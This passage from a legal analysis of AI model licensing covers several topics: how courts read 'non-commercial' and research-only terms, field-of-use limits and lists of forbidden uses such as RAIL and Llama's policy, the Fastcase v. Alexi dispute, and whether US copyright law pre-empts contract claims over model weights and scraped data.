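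The English High Court referred the main questions to the EU's Court of Justice. In *SAS Institute* (2012), the Court of Justice held that the copyright in a computer program does not cover what the program does, its programming language or the format of its data files. It also interpreted Article 5(3) of the Software Directive, which lets anyone entitled to use a program observe, study and test it to find out the ideas behind it. The law firm CMS explains that a contract cannot take this right away. *Reverse engineering and copyright in programming languages and data file formats* (2013), a note on the case in JIPLP, describes Article 5(3) as intended to permit reverse engineering to create a new program.

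The High Court then ruled for World Programming on everything except the user manuals, which the company had partly copied. The Directive permitted World Programming's conduct, so SAS could not enforce any licence term that forbade it. The Court of Appeal agreed, and in July 2014 the UK Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal.

The American courts reached the opposite result. The contract was governed by North Carolina law, which has no equivalent of Article 5(3). The trial court rejected SAS's claim that World Programming had infringed copyright in the software itself, but held that World Programming had broken the licence. In *SAS Institute, Inc. v. World Programming Limited* (2017), the Fourth Circuit upheld the finding of breach. It refused to treat the English judgment as binding, because doing so would have let a contrary European policy stop a North Carolina company from using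 its rights under North Carolina law.

World Programming argued that "production" was a technical term. Programmers distinguish a development environment, where they write and test software, from a production environment, where the public uses it or a business depends on it. On that reading, the developers had never used the Learning Edition in production. The Fourth Circuit applied the ordinary meaning instead, because the licence did not contain the word "environment" and SAS had sold the program to students. Using dictionaries, it read the clause as forbidding "the creation or manufacture of commercial goods". World Programming had breached the clause by using the Learning Edition to create a commercial product, regardless of the environment in which it did so. The court also found a breach of the ban on reverse engineering, which it held was not limited to recovering source code.

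Although the clause seemed to restrict how the software was used, the court gave decisive weight to what World Programming was making. The company broke the licence even though it did not run its own business on the Learning Edition or process any customer's data with it.

The jury set damages for the breach at $26,376,635. It also found that World Programming had obtained the licence by fraud and had broken the state's law on unfair and deceptive trade practices. That statute triples damages, which brought the total to $79,129,905. SAS could instead have taken the original sum plus $3 million in punitive damages. Most of the total came from a statute that other licensors may not be able to use, so it is a poor guide to the damages for breach of licence alone.

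SAS also asked for an injunction that would have reduced World Programming's sales, but the trial court refused and the Fourth Circuit upheld the refusal. SAS's expert had put its lost profits up to the trial at about $13.5 million, so nearly half of the jury's figure covered future losses, and SAS could not show any further harm that money would not repair. The Fourth Circuit set aside the trial court's copyright ruling because it no longer affected the outcome. The US Supreme Court declined to hear World Programming's appeal in *World Programming Limited v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2018), and in December 2018 the English High Court refused to enforce the American judgment in England.

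SAS won damages without succeeding on copyright in the software, so the case is useful to AI developers whose weights may have no copyright. But both sides accepted that the licence was a valid contract between them, and Tarn could not say the same of the drone manufacturer. An EU court would have to decide whether weights are a "computer program" before applying Article 5(3). If they are, the article would protect a company that ran Tarn-1 to learn how it worked, but it would not help the start-up, which runs the model to serve customers.

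### Non-commercial AI licences

AI developers have moved towards longer definitions than the ones courts interpreted in these cases. Mistral introduced its Non-Production License in May 2024 with Codestral, a model for writing code. IntuitionLabs quotes its central restriction, which forbids users to "supply the Mistral Models or Derivatives in the course of a commercial activity". Mistral also has a stricter Research License, under which research does not include use by a company's employees or contractors in the course of its business. Black Forest Labs' definition for the image generator FLUX.1 [dev] depends on both the type of use and whether the user receives payment for it.

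| Licence | What it tests | Internal testing by a company | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative Commons non-commercial | The main purpose of the use | Allowed unless mainly for commercial advantage | No specific term |
| Mistral Non-Production License | Whether the user supplies the model commercially or runs it in live operations | Allowed | Not treated as derivatives of the model |
| Mistral Research License | Who is using the model and why | Not allowed as part of employees' ordinary work | Under the same research limit |
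| FLUX.1 [dev] licence | Payment and the type of use | Allowed outside live operations | Commercial use allowed, except to train a competing model |

Suppose a university pays a cloud company to run a non-commercial model for its researchers. Under the Great Minds rulings, the cloud company can rely on the university's permission unless the licence provides otherwise. Tarn's licence does not mention contractors, so the arrangement would probably be lawful if the company ran its copy of Tarn-1 only for the university. A company that used one copy to sell access to every university in the country would look more like the copy shops that sold ready-made copies.

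Mistral has used the freedom the Second Circuit left to licensors. Its Non-Production License bars commercial supply of the model, including through hosted services that don't charge the customer for the model. The university could still rent empty servers and have its own staff install the weights. The cloud company would then be supplying computers rather than a model, much as a shop supplies a copier to a teacher.

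Most of these licences are clear about whether a company may evaluate a model before paying for it. Mistral's Non-Production License and the FLUX.1 [dev] licence allow such tests, while Mistral's Research License does not. The Creative Commons wording is less certain, because the company is seeking an eventual commercial advantage even though the test itself earns nothing. The general counsel's 2005 explanation would have ruled the test out. Under the current guidance, the company can reasonably argue that the test is allowed, and a licensor who also sells commercial licences has little reason to object to a test that may lead to a sale.

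How far the SAS ruling applies to the newer licences also depends on their wording. Mistral's and Black Forest Labs' licences refer to a non-production *environment*, and the absence of that word from the SAS licence counted against World Programming. On this point, the wording therefore favours a company that evaluates one of their models on a test server. If a licence says only "non-production purposes", the Fourth Circuit's reading could count against the company when its tests feed into a product.

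Tarn's start-up has a weak case under any of these definitions. It is using the model to answer real customers, and measuring the model's accuracy does not change that purpose. It would have a much better case if it had generated replies to a few hundred old emails and sent none of them. Tarn could avoid the argument by defining research and stating whether a company may run a trial, for how long and on what data.

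If a laboratory fine-tunes a non-commercial model for three years of genuine research and two of its members then start a company, the earlier work remains lawful, because a test based on use applies to each use when it happens. But the company cannot sell a service based on the fine-tuned model, since these licences also restrict modified versions. It would also need permission to copy the weights to its servers. The founders can still use their skills and published findings to train a different model.

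The founders' position is worse if they were already planning the product while they worked at the university. World Programming had no paying customers on the Learning Edition either, but the American courts still looked at what the work was for. A pitch to investors dated before the last experiments would be useful evidence for Tarn. In the EU, if weights count as a program, the founders could answer that they had only studied how the model worked, but that defence would not cover building the product on the model itself.

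Outputs cause the most confusion, because a licence can restrict the model but not its outputs. Suppose a researcher has a model write 500 short stories for a study of readers, and a publisher later offers to print them. Under Mistral's Non-Production License, "Outputs are not considered as Derivatives", so the ban on supplying the model commercially does not cover the stories, according to IntuitionLabs. Selling them would breach the Research License, which also limits outputs to research. A Creative Commons licence probably would not prevent the sale, since the stories are unlikely to be copies or adaptations of the weights and the researcher generated them for a study. Tarn's licence should not prevent it either, because it restricts what people run the model for and mentions outputs only in its ban on training a competing model. If the publisher had commissioned the stories first, the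 researcher would have been running the model for money, which both the Creative Commons licence and Tarn's would restrict.

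## Field-of-use limits and lists of forbidden uses

Tarn's licence allows only research and separately forbids weapons targeting. If a museum wanted to use Tarn-1 to translate its labels, the weapons ban would not affect it, but the research limit would rule the project out, even though Tarn would probably not mind. A licence granted for one purpose also excludes other uses that the licensor never thought about, which a general licence with a list of forbidden uses would allow.

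The two forms also differ in what the licensor has to prove. In *Bourne v. Walt Disney* (1995), a dispute over songs from Disney's early films, the Second Circuit held that when both sides accept that a licence exists and disagree only about its scope, the copyright owner must show that the copying fell outside it. Against the start-up, Tarn needs to show only that answering customers' email is not research, and a few of the emails would be enough evidence. To enforce the weapons ban, it must show that somebody used Tarn-1 to pick targets, on a machine Tarn cannot see and probably inside an organisation that keeps such work secret. A one-purpose grant is also easier to present as a condition than a list of forbidden uses.

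### Patented goods sold for one use

Field-of-use limits have a longer history in patent law than in software licensing. *General Talking Pictures v. Western Electric* (1938) concerned patented amplifiers suitable for home radios or cinemas. The patent owners had licensed the American Transformer Company to make and sell them only for home, amateur and experimental radio. The company sold some to General Talking Pictures for use in cinemas, and both companies knew that the licence did not allow it. The US Supreme Court held that both had infringed the patents, because a manufacturer that knowingly sells for a purpose outside its licence is in the same position as one with no licence.

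*Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017) set the limit of that principle. Lexmark sold toner cartridges at full price, or at about 20% off to customers who agreed to use the cartridge once and return it only to Lexmark. Other companies collected, refilled and resold the empty cartridges, and Lexmark sued several of them, including Impression Products, for patent infringement. The Supreme Court ruled that a patent owner who sells an item gives up its patent rights in that item, whatever restrictions it attaches to the sale. This rule, called exhaustion, is the patent equivalent of the first-sale rule in copyright. Lexmark might still have had a contract claim against the customers who agreed to the restrictions, but Impression Products had made no such agreement.

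The Court explained that the 1938 case concerned a sale the patent owner had never authorised. If American Transformer had sold an amplifier for home use and the buyer had later moved it to a cinema, the patent owner would have had no patent claim. A patent owner can therefore control which sales a licensee makes, but not what a buyer does after a permitted sale.

Suppose Tarn had a patent on part of how its model runs and let a manufacturer build Tarn-1 only into hospital equipment. If the manufacturer knowingly sold a unit to an arms company, both companies would infringe the patent. If a hospital bought a unit and later sold it to the arms company, Tarn would have no patent claim.

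Giving the model away might not avoid patent exhaustion. In 2013 the Federal Circuit held that a gift exhausts a patent just as a sale does, in a case about blood-glucose meters that the maker mostly gave away. Tarn would have to argue that its users never became owners of their copies, as software publishers argue about discs and downloads.

### Internal research in Fastcase v. Alexi

The most relevant pending case on a purpose limit concerns data for an AI product. In December 2021 Fastcase, a US legal publisher with a large database of court decisions, licensed data to Alexi, a Toronto company that sold legal research memos to lawyers. Alexi paid $240,000 a year, according to its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Its Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026). The agreement allowed use for one purpose, "internal research purposes", and ruled out two broad categories, use "for commercial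 purposes or for any purpose which is competitive with Fastcase". Copyright does not cover the text of court decisions, so the restriction depends mainly on the contract, as it did for the telephone listings in *ProCD*.

Alexi's product changed over the next four years, and in early 2025 the company launched a chat-based subscription service that lets customers ask legal questions, ask follow-ups and open the full text of cited cases. Fastcase terminated the agreement and sued in the federal trial court in Washington, D.C. in November 2025, shortly after the legal software company Clio acquired Fastcase's parent.

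Fastcase (2026) conceded in a footnote to its June brief that training was not in itself a breach, so long as only Alexi's own team used the resulting tool to research and write memos. The case had at first seemed likely to decide whether a research licence covers training a commercial AI model. Fastcase alleged that Alexi had trained its product on the data, and LawFuel's *Clio's Fastcase sues Alexi over AI training and Trademarks* reported, citing Reuters, that Fastcase wanted the court to order the destruction of model weights. The concession makes that demand harder to justify and moves the dispute from how Alexi built its tool to who does the research with it.

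In its complaint, Fastcase (2025) defined internal research as work by Alexi's own staff lawyers. In its later brief, it draws a slightly different distinction, between research by Alexi's team and research that customers do themselves through the chat service. Alexi replies that customers never search the database, because Alexi's software does that on Alexi's systems, as before, and passes them an answer. The agreement does not contain the word "human", and Fastcase supplied the data in a form meant for software. Alexi argues that if it had wanted its lawyers to do the searching, it could have bought them ordinary Fastcase accounts for $95 a month each.

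Fastcase has the stronger argument about ordinary language. A company that sells a research service to the public would not usually call its customers' questions its internal research. But the old memo service also answered customers' questions, and Fastcase accepts that the licence covered it. The judge would have to draw a line somewhere between answering one question from a customer with a memo and answering ten with ten short answers.

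The ban on commercial purposes is harder to apply literally, since Alexi was already selling memos when Fastcase signed the agreement. A ban on every paid use would have left Alexi with almost nothing for its $240,000. Alexi says the phrase only barred it from reselling the data, and points to a Fastcase document that described the restriction as covering "bulk sale". On competition, LawNext's *Fastcase and Alexi Head to Court This Week in High-Stakes Fight* (2026) reports Alexi's argument that Fastcase has not identified one subscriber it lost to Alexi. Fastcase answers that Alexi markets its service as legal research software, which is what Fastcase sells.

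The parties signed a year before ChatGPT appeared, and Proskauer (2025) sees the case as an example of the old problem of how to apply a licence to technology that nobody had in mind. Courts faced it when films moved to video. In *Cohen v. Paramount* (1988), a songwriter had licensed his song for use in a film shown in cinemas and on television. The Ninth Circuit held that the licence did not extend to videocassettes, partly because it reserved every right it did not grant. Ten years later, the Second Circuit held that Disney's 1939 licence to use Stravinsky's *The Rite of Spring* in a motion picture did cover the video version of *Fantasia*, because the words were broad enough. The wording decided both cases, and a clause that permits only "internal research" gives a licensee less room for a new technology than a general licence with exceptions would.

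Alexi may have a stronger argument from the parties' conduct than from the contract's wording. It says Fastcase knew for almost four years that Alexi was an AI company, and honoured Alexi's chief executive for the technology in 2023. Where a contract is ambiguous, courts give weight to what each side accepted without complaint. Alexi also says that Fastcase invented the breach because the agreement gave any buyer of Alexi an option to purchase the whole database, which Clio considered a threat. Fastcase denies this, and adds that under District of Columbia law a real breach justifies termination whatever the motive. An AI developer that publicly praises a product built on its model, then sues when the product becomes a rival, should expect the same argument about its conduct.

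The court's early rulings did not interpret the clause. On 18 December 2025 it refused Alexi a temporary restraining order (TRO) that would have restored its access to new data, because it found the claimed harm "too speculative". Alexi's *Memo in Support of TRO* (2025) described its use of the data as part of an internal process for writing memos. In February 2026 Judge Richard Leon ordered fast-track evidence-gathering on the contract claims alone and set a hearing on both sides' motions for 8 July 2026.

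### How the lists are built

Lists of forbidden uses follow the other pattern. Responsible AI licences, or RAILs, grant a broad, free permission and list the forbidden uses in an attachment. CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, which Stability AI used for Stable Diffusion in 2022, is typical. Its grant of rights is "subject to the terms and conditions" of the licence, and its use restrictions fall under a heading that begins "Conditions of usage". Like Blizzard's heading in the *World of Warcraft* case, this heading would probably not be enough to make the restrictions conditions in the copyright sense. Anyone who passes the model on must impose the same restrictions on the next user.

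Meta's acceptable-use policy for Llama groups its bans under headings such as breaking the law, endangering life and deceiving people. The two texts cover much of the same ground in different words:

| Subject | CreativeML OpenRAIL-M | Meta's Llama policy |
|---|---|---|
| Military use | No specific ban | "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" |
| Disinformation | "verifiably false information" spread "with the purpose of harming others" | "the creation or promotion of disinformation" |
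| Professional advice | "medical advice and medical results interpretation" | "unauthorized or unlicensed practice of any profession" |
| Harassment | "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others" | "harassment, abuse, threatening, or bullying" |

These differences change who is in breach. A hospital whose qualified doctors use a model to help interpret scans complies with Meta's clause on professional practice, because the doctors are licensed to practise. The same hospital appears to breach the OpenRAIL-M clause, which has no exception for doctors. A propagandist who spreads false stories to win an election, without intending to harm anyone in particular, more clearly breaches Meta's policy than OpenRAIL-M.

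Meta's military ban may be narrower than the quoted words suggest, because they appear as an example under a broader ban on activities "that present a risk of death or bodily harm to individuals". An army that used Llama to answer soldiers' questions about pay could argue that this use presents no such risk and so falls outside the clause. Meta could answer that its policy expressly names military use, and a court could reasonably accept either reading.

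### How common the lists are

Licences of this kind hardly existed before 2022. Some of RAIL's originators reported in a 2024 paper on standardising the clauses that about 40,000 repositories had adopted them by the end of 2023. They also found that the share of licensed models with such clauses rose from almost nothing to more than 20% in the 18 months from mid-2022.

*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) gives the most thorough later count. It examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. RAIL and similar licences covered 12.1% of the licensed models, or roughly 78,000, while conventional open-source licences covered 61.5%. If this paper and the earlier one counted in the same way, the number of restricted models rose while their share fell. Chae and colleagues' more recent figure of 21.2% covers only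 the 500 most-downloaded models, where a few large developers have a much greater effect on the total.

McDuff and colleagues also studied a free online tool that builds a RAIL licence from a menu. Every licence it produces includes ten standard clauses, and the user can add up to 15 more. Between March 2024 and May 2025 people used it to create 308 licences, excluding obvious tests. Research-only licences were the most common type. Nearly half of the licences covered source code, although earlier lists had applied mostly to models and their end uses.

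Clauses about deceiving people, breaking the law and spreading malware were the most common, while clauses about warfare, injury or death were among the least common. The researchers suggest that people find it hard to imagine a text generator causing physical harm, and expect such clauses to become more common as robots use these models. Ten clauses are compulsory, so the totals reflect the tool's design as well as its users' concerns.

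### Whether the clauses are too vague

In *AI Licensing Can't Balance "Open" with "Responsible"* (2023), software licensing lawyer Kate Downing argued that many of these licences' restrictions are too vague for a company to know whether it is complying, and that private licences are a poor substitute for legislation. Lawyers who advise companies have to take the vagueness seriously, because a company that guesses wrong can lose its licence.

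The ban on disparaging others is easy to criticise because it does not require the disparagement to be false or unfair, so it covers a theatre critic who uses a model to polish a savage review of a director's work. "Medical advice" could cover a running app that tells a user with a sore knee to rest. The drafters presumably intended neither result, but a licensee can rely only on the wording.

Other clauses are more precise. OpenRAIL-M forbids "fully automated decision making" that adversely affects a person's legal rights. A landlord whose software rejects tenants without human involvement can see the risk of breach and avoid it by having a person make the decision. The disinformation clause is also fairly precise, but the licensor would have to prove both that the information was false and that the user meant to harm someone. Drafters often face this trade-off between terms that are easy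 to understand and terms whose breach is easy to prove.

Vagueness seldom makes a contract term void in the United States. The constitutional rule against vague laws applies to governments, and a private promise needs only to be certain enough for a court to tell whether somebody broke it. A court that found "disparage" unclear would normally choose a reasonable meaning, and might prefer the reading less favourable to the party that wrote it. German law is stricter and can make an unclear standard term void. But even an unclear clause can be plain in some cases. A court would be unsure whether Tarn's ban on "weapons targeting" covered a mapping program that an army later bought, but would have no doubt that it covered the drone manufacturer.

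RAIL's supporters have answered mainly by proposing standard wording. Their 2024 paper argued that inconsistent clauses confuse users, and proposed tools that would let developers choose from a common set. McDuff and colleagues, including two of the researchers who first proposed these licences, found that most current licences draw on a list of 25 clauses. Some licences share almost identical text, and the standards body IEEE has now published a standard for RAIL licences.

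Standard wording would let lawyers learn one set of clauses instead of dozens, and a ruling on one licence would help in interpreting the others. It would not make the wording clearer. A clause that forbids disparaging others would still cover a theatre critic's bad review, however many licences used it. McDuff and colleagues acknowledge that the clauses cause uncertainty for developers, especially when nobody has standardised them or tested them in court. They treat the clauses as an option for developers, not as something every licence should include.

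### The open-source objection

Some critics would reject even a clear list. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the accepted definition of open-source software, requires that a licence not restrict anyone from using a program in a particular "field of endeavor", giving business and genetic research as examples. The free software movement has a similar principle, the freedom to run a program for any purpose. Its founder, Richard Stallman, compared restrictions on use to selling pens with conditions on what people may write.

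The rule also has a practical purpose, because a computer system may combine thousands of programs by different authors. If each author banned the uses they disapproved of, a company would have to check its business against every list, and a hospital might find that one small component forbade medical work. The same problem arises in AI when developers combine datasets and models. The Allen Institute for AI first released Dolma, a collection of training text, under a licence with use restrictions. According to McDuff and colleagues, switching Dolma to an open licence let the institute release the models trained on it under Apache 2.0.

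In 2002 Douglas Crockford, who popularised the JSON data-exchange format, released JSON software under the permissive MIT licence with an added moral restriction: "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil." Crockford has said that IBM's lawyers asked for an exemption, and that he gave IBM and its "customers, partners, and minions" permission to use his code for evil. The Debian project, which produces a version of the Linux operating system, treated the licence as non-free. In 2016 the Apache Software Foundation barred its projects from using software under it.

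Crockford's sentence would be very hard to enforce, because no court could say what counts as evil in general. Organisations that take licences seriously stopped using the code or asked for permission, while anyone with bad intentions could ignore it. A modern list of specific forbidden uses is far easier to apply, but it too can restrain a cautious hospital that reads the clause on medical advice without deterring a fraudster, who will not read the clause on fraud.

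The objection does not change whether a restriction is legally binding, because a licence can fall outside the definition of open source and still be a valid contract, as most commercial software licences are. But it affects which restrictions developers are willing to impose. Stability AI, for example, moved from a RAIL licence for Stable Diffusion to an open-source licence and back again.

### The Chinese military and Llama

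On 1 November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had adapted Llama for military use. Six researchers from three institutions had described the work in a paper that June. Two of the institutions are part of the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's main research body. The researchers took an early version of Llama with 13 billion weights and trained it further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. The resulting model, ChatBIT, was meant to gather and process intelligence and help commanders make decisions. Reuters also found a paper in which two researchers at a state aerospace company described using Llama 2 in work on jamming enemy electronics from aircraft.

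Meta said that any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorised and contrary to its acceptable-use policy. This is hard to dispute if the policy bound the researchers, because a tool that helps commanders plan operations falls within the ban on military and warfare uses on any reading. The case therefore does not raise the problem of vagueness that hospitals and theatre critics face.

Meta did not sue. It would have faced the same difficulties as Tarn does with the drone manufacturer. A Chinese laboratory could have obtained a leaked or re-uploaded copy without clicking to accept the licence. Even a judgment in California would have been very difficult to enforce against an arm of the Chinese military, and Meta could not have taken the model back.

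The breach came to light, and Meta could object to it, only because the researchers published their work. Existing software can help identify where people are using a licensed model, but McDuff and colleagues found that tools for detecting how they use it are "severely lacking".

Three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that it was making Llama available to US government agencies working on defence and national security, and to contractors including Lockheed Martin and Palantir. The policy's military ban would otherwise have applied to much of that work, so Meta had to make an exception, which it could do because the ban was a term in its own licence. In effect, the clause required American contractors to get Meta's permission, because they have a reason to ask before using the model and a reputation to protect.

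## When copyright law overrides a contract

If Tarn's weights have no copyright, its main remaining claims are under its contracts with the laboratory and the start-up. But US copyright law can defeat a contract claim, even against a user who accepted the terms and clearly broke them. Contract law in the United States is state law, and federal law displaces state law that duplicates it or interferes with it. This is called pre-emption, and US courts disagree about how far it applies to contracts.

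### Express and conflict pre-emption

Express pre-emption comes from section 301 of the Copyright Act. A state-law claim fails if it concerns material within the subject matter of copyright, such as writing, music or software, and the right it asserts is "equivalent" to one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or distributing the work.

To judge equivalence, courts look for an "extra element", something the claimant must prove beyond the copying. A state law against copying novels without permission would have none. Limiting that law to people who copied knowingly would not add one, because the Second Circuit has held that awareness or intent changes a claim's scope but not its nature. A trade secret claim usually survives, since the claimant must show that somebody broke a duty of confidence. For licences, the dispute is over whether the user's promise counts as an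 extra element. Every contract claim involves a promise, so if a promise is always enough, section 301 never overrides a contract.

Conflict pre-emption, which is separate from section 301, applies when enforcing state law would obstruct the aims of a federal statute. Whether it would is largely a matter of judgement. If a bookshop made customers promise never to review the novels they bought, section 301 would probably not pre-empt the promise, because reviewing is not one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights. But copyright law is designed to leave room for criticism, and a court could find that enforcing the promise would defeat that aim.

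Courts have mostly relied on express pre-emption in contract cases. Many scholars, including Henderson and Lemley, want courts to take conflict pre-emption more seriously.

### Material that copyright leaves free

Most courts have held that copyright law can displace a contract even when the contract covers something copyright does not protect. They reason that Congress left facts and unoriginal collections free for everyone to use, and that a state would undo that choice if it let publishers own them. In *ProCD*, Judge Easterbrook treated the telephone listings as within the subject matter of copyright, even though he assumed that copyright did not protect them. The Sixth Circuit, quoting an earlier case, described the shadow of pre-emption as "notably broader than the wing of its protection".

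Weights are a harder case than telephone listings. If copyright fails because no human wrote them, Tarn could argue that they are not a "work of authorship", so section 301 does not reach them. The Eleventh Circuit reasoned similarly about ideas in *Dunlap v. G&L Holding Group* (2004). It held that because copyright categorically excludes ideas, a man could sue under state law for the taking of his idea. Henderson and Lemley think the decision contradicts the statute and the court's own earlier rulings, and they hope other courts will ignore it. They accept, though, that some courts may use it to avoid the question in AI cases.

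Under that approach, contracts would be safest from pre-emption when they cover the material least like anything copyright protects, which is hard to reconcile with the purpose of section 301. A court could avoid this result by treating a file of weights as a program or compilation that does not qualify for protection. The start-up would then have a pre-emption argument, but would still have to show that Tarn's contract right is equivalent to copyright.

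### Easterbrook's argument in *ProCD*

Easterbrook reasoned that the rights created by a contract are not equivalent to copyright, because a copyright is a right against the world, while a contract binds only the people who make it and "strangers may do as they please". Someone who found ProCD's discs in the street could have used the listings freely, so the licence had not created an exclusive right.

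Easterbrook gave the example of a law student who gets cheap access to a database of public-domain documents by promising to use it only for study. The student cannot resell that access to a law firm, even though nobody owns the documents. Similarly, if ProCD had promised $100 for every telephone directory it lacked, it would have had to pay, although the listings were not copyrighted. Easterbrook also thought enforcing the licence benefited the public because it let ProCD charge households less than businesses. But he thought it prudent not to rule that copyright law can never override something labelled a contract.

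This reasoning protects Tarn's claims against the laboratory and the start-up. But it means the licence does not bind the drone manufacturer, just as it would not bind the person who found the discs in the street.

Critics reply that this argument describes a bargain between two people, but ProCD imposed one form on every customer. If every lawful copy comes with the same promise, few people with a copy are outside the contract, and the publisher has most of the protection that copyright would have given it. The law professor Guy Rub, in *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For*, describes such forms as creating "an almost property-like regulatory scheme". He is much more willing to enforce a negotiated contract, even one made purely for profit, because both sides chose its terms.

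Open-weight licences are more exposed to this objection than ProCD's licence was, because many of them require each user to impose the terms on the next. The more consistently users do this, the fewer people are left who aren't bound by the licence, so every copy that circulates without the terms strengthens Tarn's legal argument here.

Many courts have followed *ProCD*. In 2017 Rub counted five federal appeals courts, the Fifth, Seventh, Ninth, Eleventh and Federal Circuits, that would not let section 301 defeat a contract claim. Henderson and Lemley place the Second and Sixth Circuits on the other side, and perhaps now the Ninth. The Ninth Circuit's position matters most to the many developers based in California. Henderson and Lemley point out that the *ProCD* court never ruled on conflict pre-emption, although the parties had argued it, so a court that follows the decision could still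 consider that ground.

### Bans on reverse engineering

*Vault Corp. v. Quaid Software* (1988) applied conflict pre-emption to a software licence. Vault sold floppy disks that software publishers used to stop customers from running copies of their programs. Quaid took Vault's program apart and sold software that got round the protection. Vault's licence forbade customers to decompile or disassemble the program, that is, to turn its machine instructions back into something a programmer can read, and a Louisiana statute declared such terms enforceable.

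The Fifth Circuit refused to enforce the ban. Federal law gives people who own a copy of a program the right to copy or adapt it in order to use it, and the court held that Louisiana could not authorise publishers to take that right away. The decision is fairly narrow, because Louisiana had passed a law specifically for software licences, whereas Tarn would rely on the ordinary contract law that applies to every kind of agreement.

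The Federal Circuit considered a claim under ordinary contract law in *Bowers v. Baystate Technologies* (2003). Harold Bowers sold an add-on that made computer-aided design software easier to use, under a shrink-wrap licence that forbade reverse engineering. Baystate, which sold a competing add-on, examined the product and released its own version with many of the same features. A jury awarded Bowers about $3.8 million for breach of contract, and the Federal Circuit upheld the award. The majority followed *ProCD* and held that private parties may give up by contract a freedom to reverse engineer that copyright law would otherwise allow.

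Judge Dyk dissented on this point. He accepted that two companies could negotiate such a ban, but not that a state could let a publisher remove the fair use defence by printing a few words on its packaging. He reasoned that a publisher could remove the buyer's right to resell a copy in the same way. Two decades later, a California judge drew a similar distinction between negotiated and mass-market terms.

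### Song lyrics and social media posts

Genius runs a website where music fans write out song lyrics. It alleged that Google had obtained its transcriptions through another company and shown them in search results, and that this reduced visits to its site. Genius had hidden a pattern of straight and curly apostrophes in the text, which gave it evidence of the copying. The songwriters and publishers owned the lyrics, so Genius could not sue for infringement and relied instead on its terms of service. Google argued that it had paid the owners.

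In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), the Second Circuit held that section 301 barred the claim. Genius was trying to control the copying of lyrics and the making of new works from them, which copyright already covers, and the contract did not change that. The ruling was a summary order, which does not bind later panels of the court. In June 2023 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case, leaving the disagreement between the appeals courts unresolved.

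*X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024) reached a similar result through conflict pre-emption. Bright Data collected public posts from the social network X and sold the data, and X sued over the breach of its terms, among other claims. Judge William Alsup, of the federal trial court in San Francisco, held that copyright law displaced the claims about scraping and selling. (Claims about harm to X's computers raised a separate problem, since X had not shown damage.)

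Alsup gave three reasons. X's users own the copyright in their posts and give X only a non-exclusive licence, so X was claiming a right to exclude that it did not have. Its terms forbade copying even where the copying was fair use. They also restricted material that Congress had left free for anyone to use, such as user names and counts of likes. He said he was concerned with standard terms imposed on hundreds of millions of people, not an "arm's length contract between two sophisticated parties".

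Alsup also considered what X wanted to protect. He wrote that state privacy laws would not be overridden, because they serve a purpose outside copyright. But X sold access to the same data, so its interest was in payment, which is the interest copyright serves. Rub welcomed the ruling because it asked whether the contract undermined copyright policy, whereas courts had usually asked whether contracts resemble copyright. This also let Alsup avoid the Ninth Circuit's earlier decisions, which had dealt with section 301. But Rub doubted that the ruling would settle the question. Platforms have reasonable counterarguments, and he cited an earlier scraping dispute that LinkedIn ultimately won by enforcing its user agreement.

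### Reddit's claims against Anthropic

Another judge of the same court took a different view two years later. Reddit, the discussion site, sued Anthropic in a California state court in June 2025, alleging that the company had scraped its users' posts to train the Claude models. It brought five claims under state law, including breach of contract, and none for copyright infringement. That choice deprived Anthropic of the fair use defence, which AI companies use in copyright cases but which does not apply to contract claims. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court*, the intellectual property lawyer Vivek Jayaram said that Reddit wanted to avoid a pure copyright fight because copyright claims are harder to prove.

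Anthropic moved Reddit's lawsuit to federal court, which alone can hear copyright suits, by arguing that the claims were in substance copyright claims. On 30 March 2026 Judge Trina Thompson rejected that argument and sent the case back to state court. She accepted that Reddit's content probably fell within the subject matter of copyright, but found that each claim had an element beyond those of a copyright claim. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, Reddit alleged broken limits on "the method and purpose of access", interference with the site's computers, broken privacy commitments to users and false statements by Anthropic.

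On the contract claim, Thompson held that Reddit's ban on scraping for commercial use imposed obligations that copyright does not, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not...* (2026). That is a generous reading of the extra-element test, since Genius lost even though it had also complained of commercial copying that its terms forbade.

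The order supports licensors less strongly than its result suggests. The company that moves a case to federal court must justify the move, and Thompson had to reject federal jurisdiction if there was "any doubt". A judge deciding whether the claims fail would not apply that rule. Thompson also relied on Reddit's allegations, which Anthropic had not yet had to answer. Federal law generally bars appeals against orders of this kind, so the Ninth Circuit is unlikely to review her reasoning.

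On 12 August 2026 Judge Harold Kahn of the state court heard nearly two hours of argument on Anthropic's request to dismiss Reddit's claims as pre-empted, according to the Daily Journal's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing* (2026). He seemed receptive to Reddit's argument about privacy but gave no sign of how he would rule, according to Miller's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit* (2026).

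Reddit has done less well in New York, where it sued SerpApi, which sells a scraping tool, and the AI search company Perplexity over Reddit posts taken from Google's search results. The federal court held that copyright law displaced the claims for unjust enrichment and unfair competition because both were essentially about unauthorised copying, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026). Getting round Google's technical barriers did not make them different enough from copyright claims. Reddit brought no contract claim, so the ruling does not settle what New York courts would do with an AI licence. But Thompson had let an unjust enrichment claim through on similar facts, so where a licensor sues may matter as much as the wording of its terms.

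AI companies have conflicting interests in these cases. A ruling that mass-market terms cannot restrict copying would weaken some of the restrictions Anthropic places on its customers' use of Claude. Henderson and Lemley suggest that developers who depend on scraped data would still gain more than they lost from such a ruling, and that this may be one reason they have not sued to enforce their own terms.

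### Whether the X ruling extends to model weights

Henderson and Lemley think Alsup's approach could decide many disputes over AI terms if other courts adopt it. Developers mostly have no copyright in their weights or in what their models produce, so standard terms would give them by contract a control that Congress withheld. They think bans on competing are the most likely to fail and bans on harmful uses the most likely to survive.

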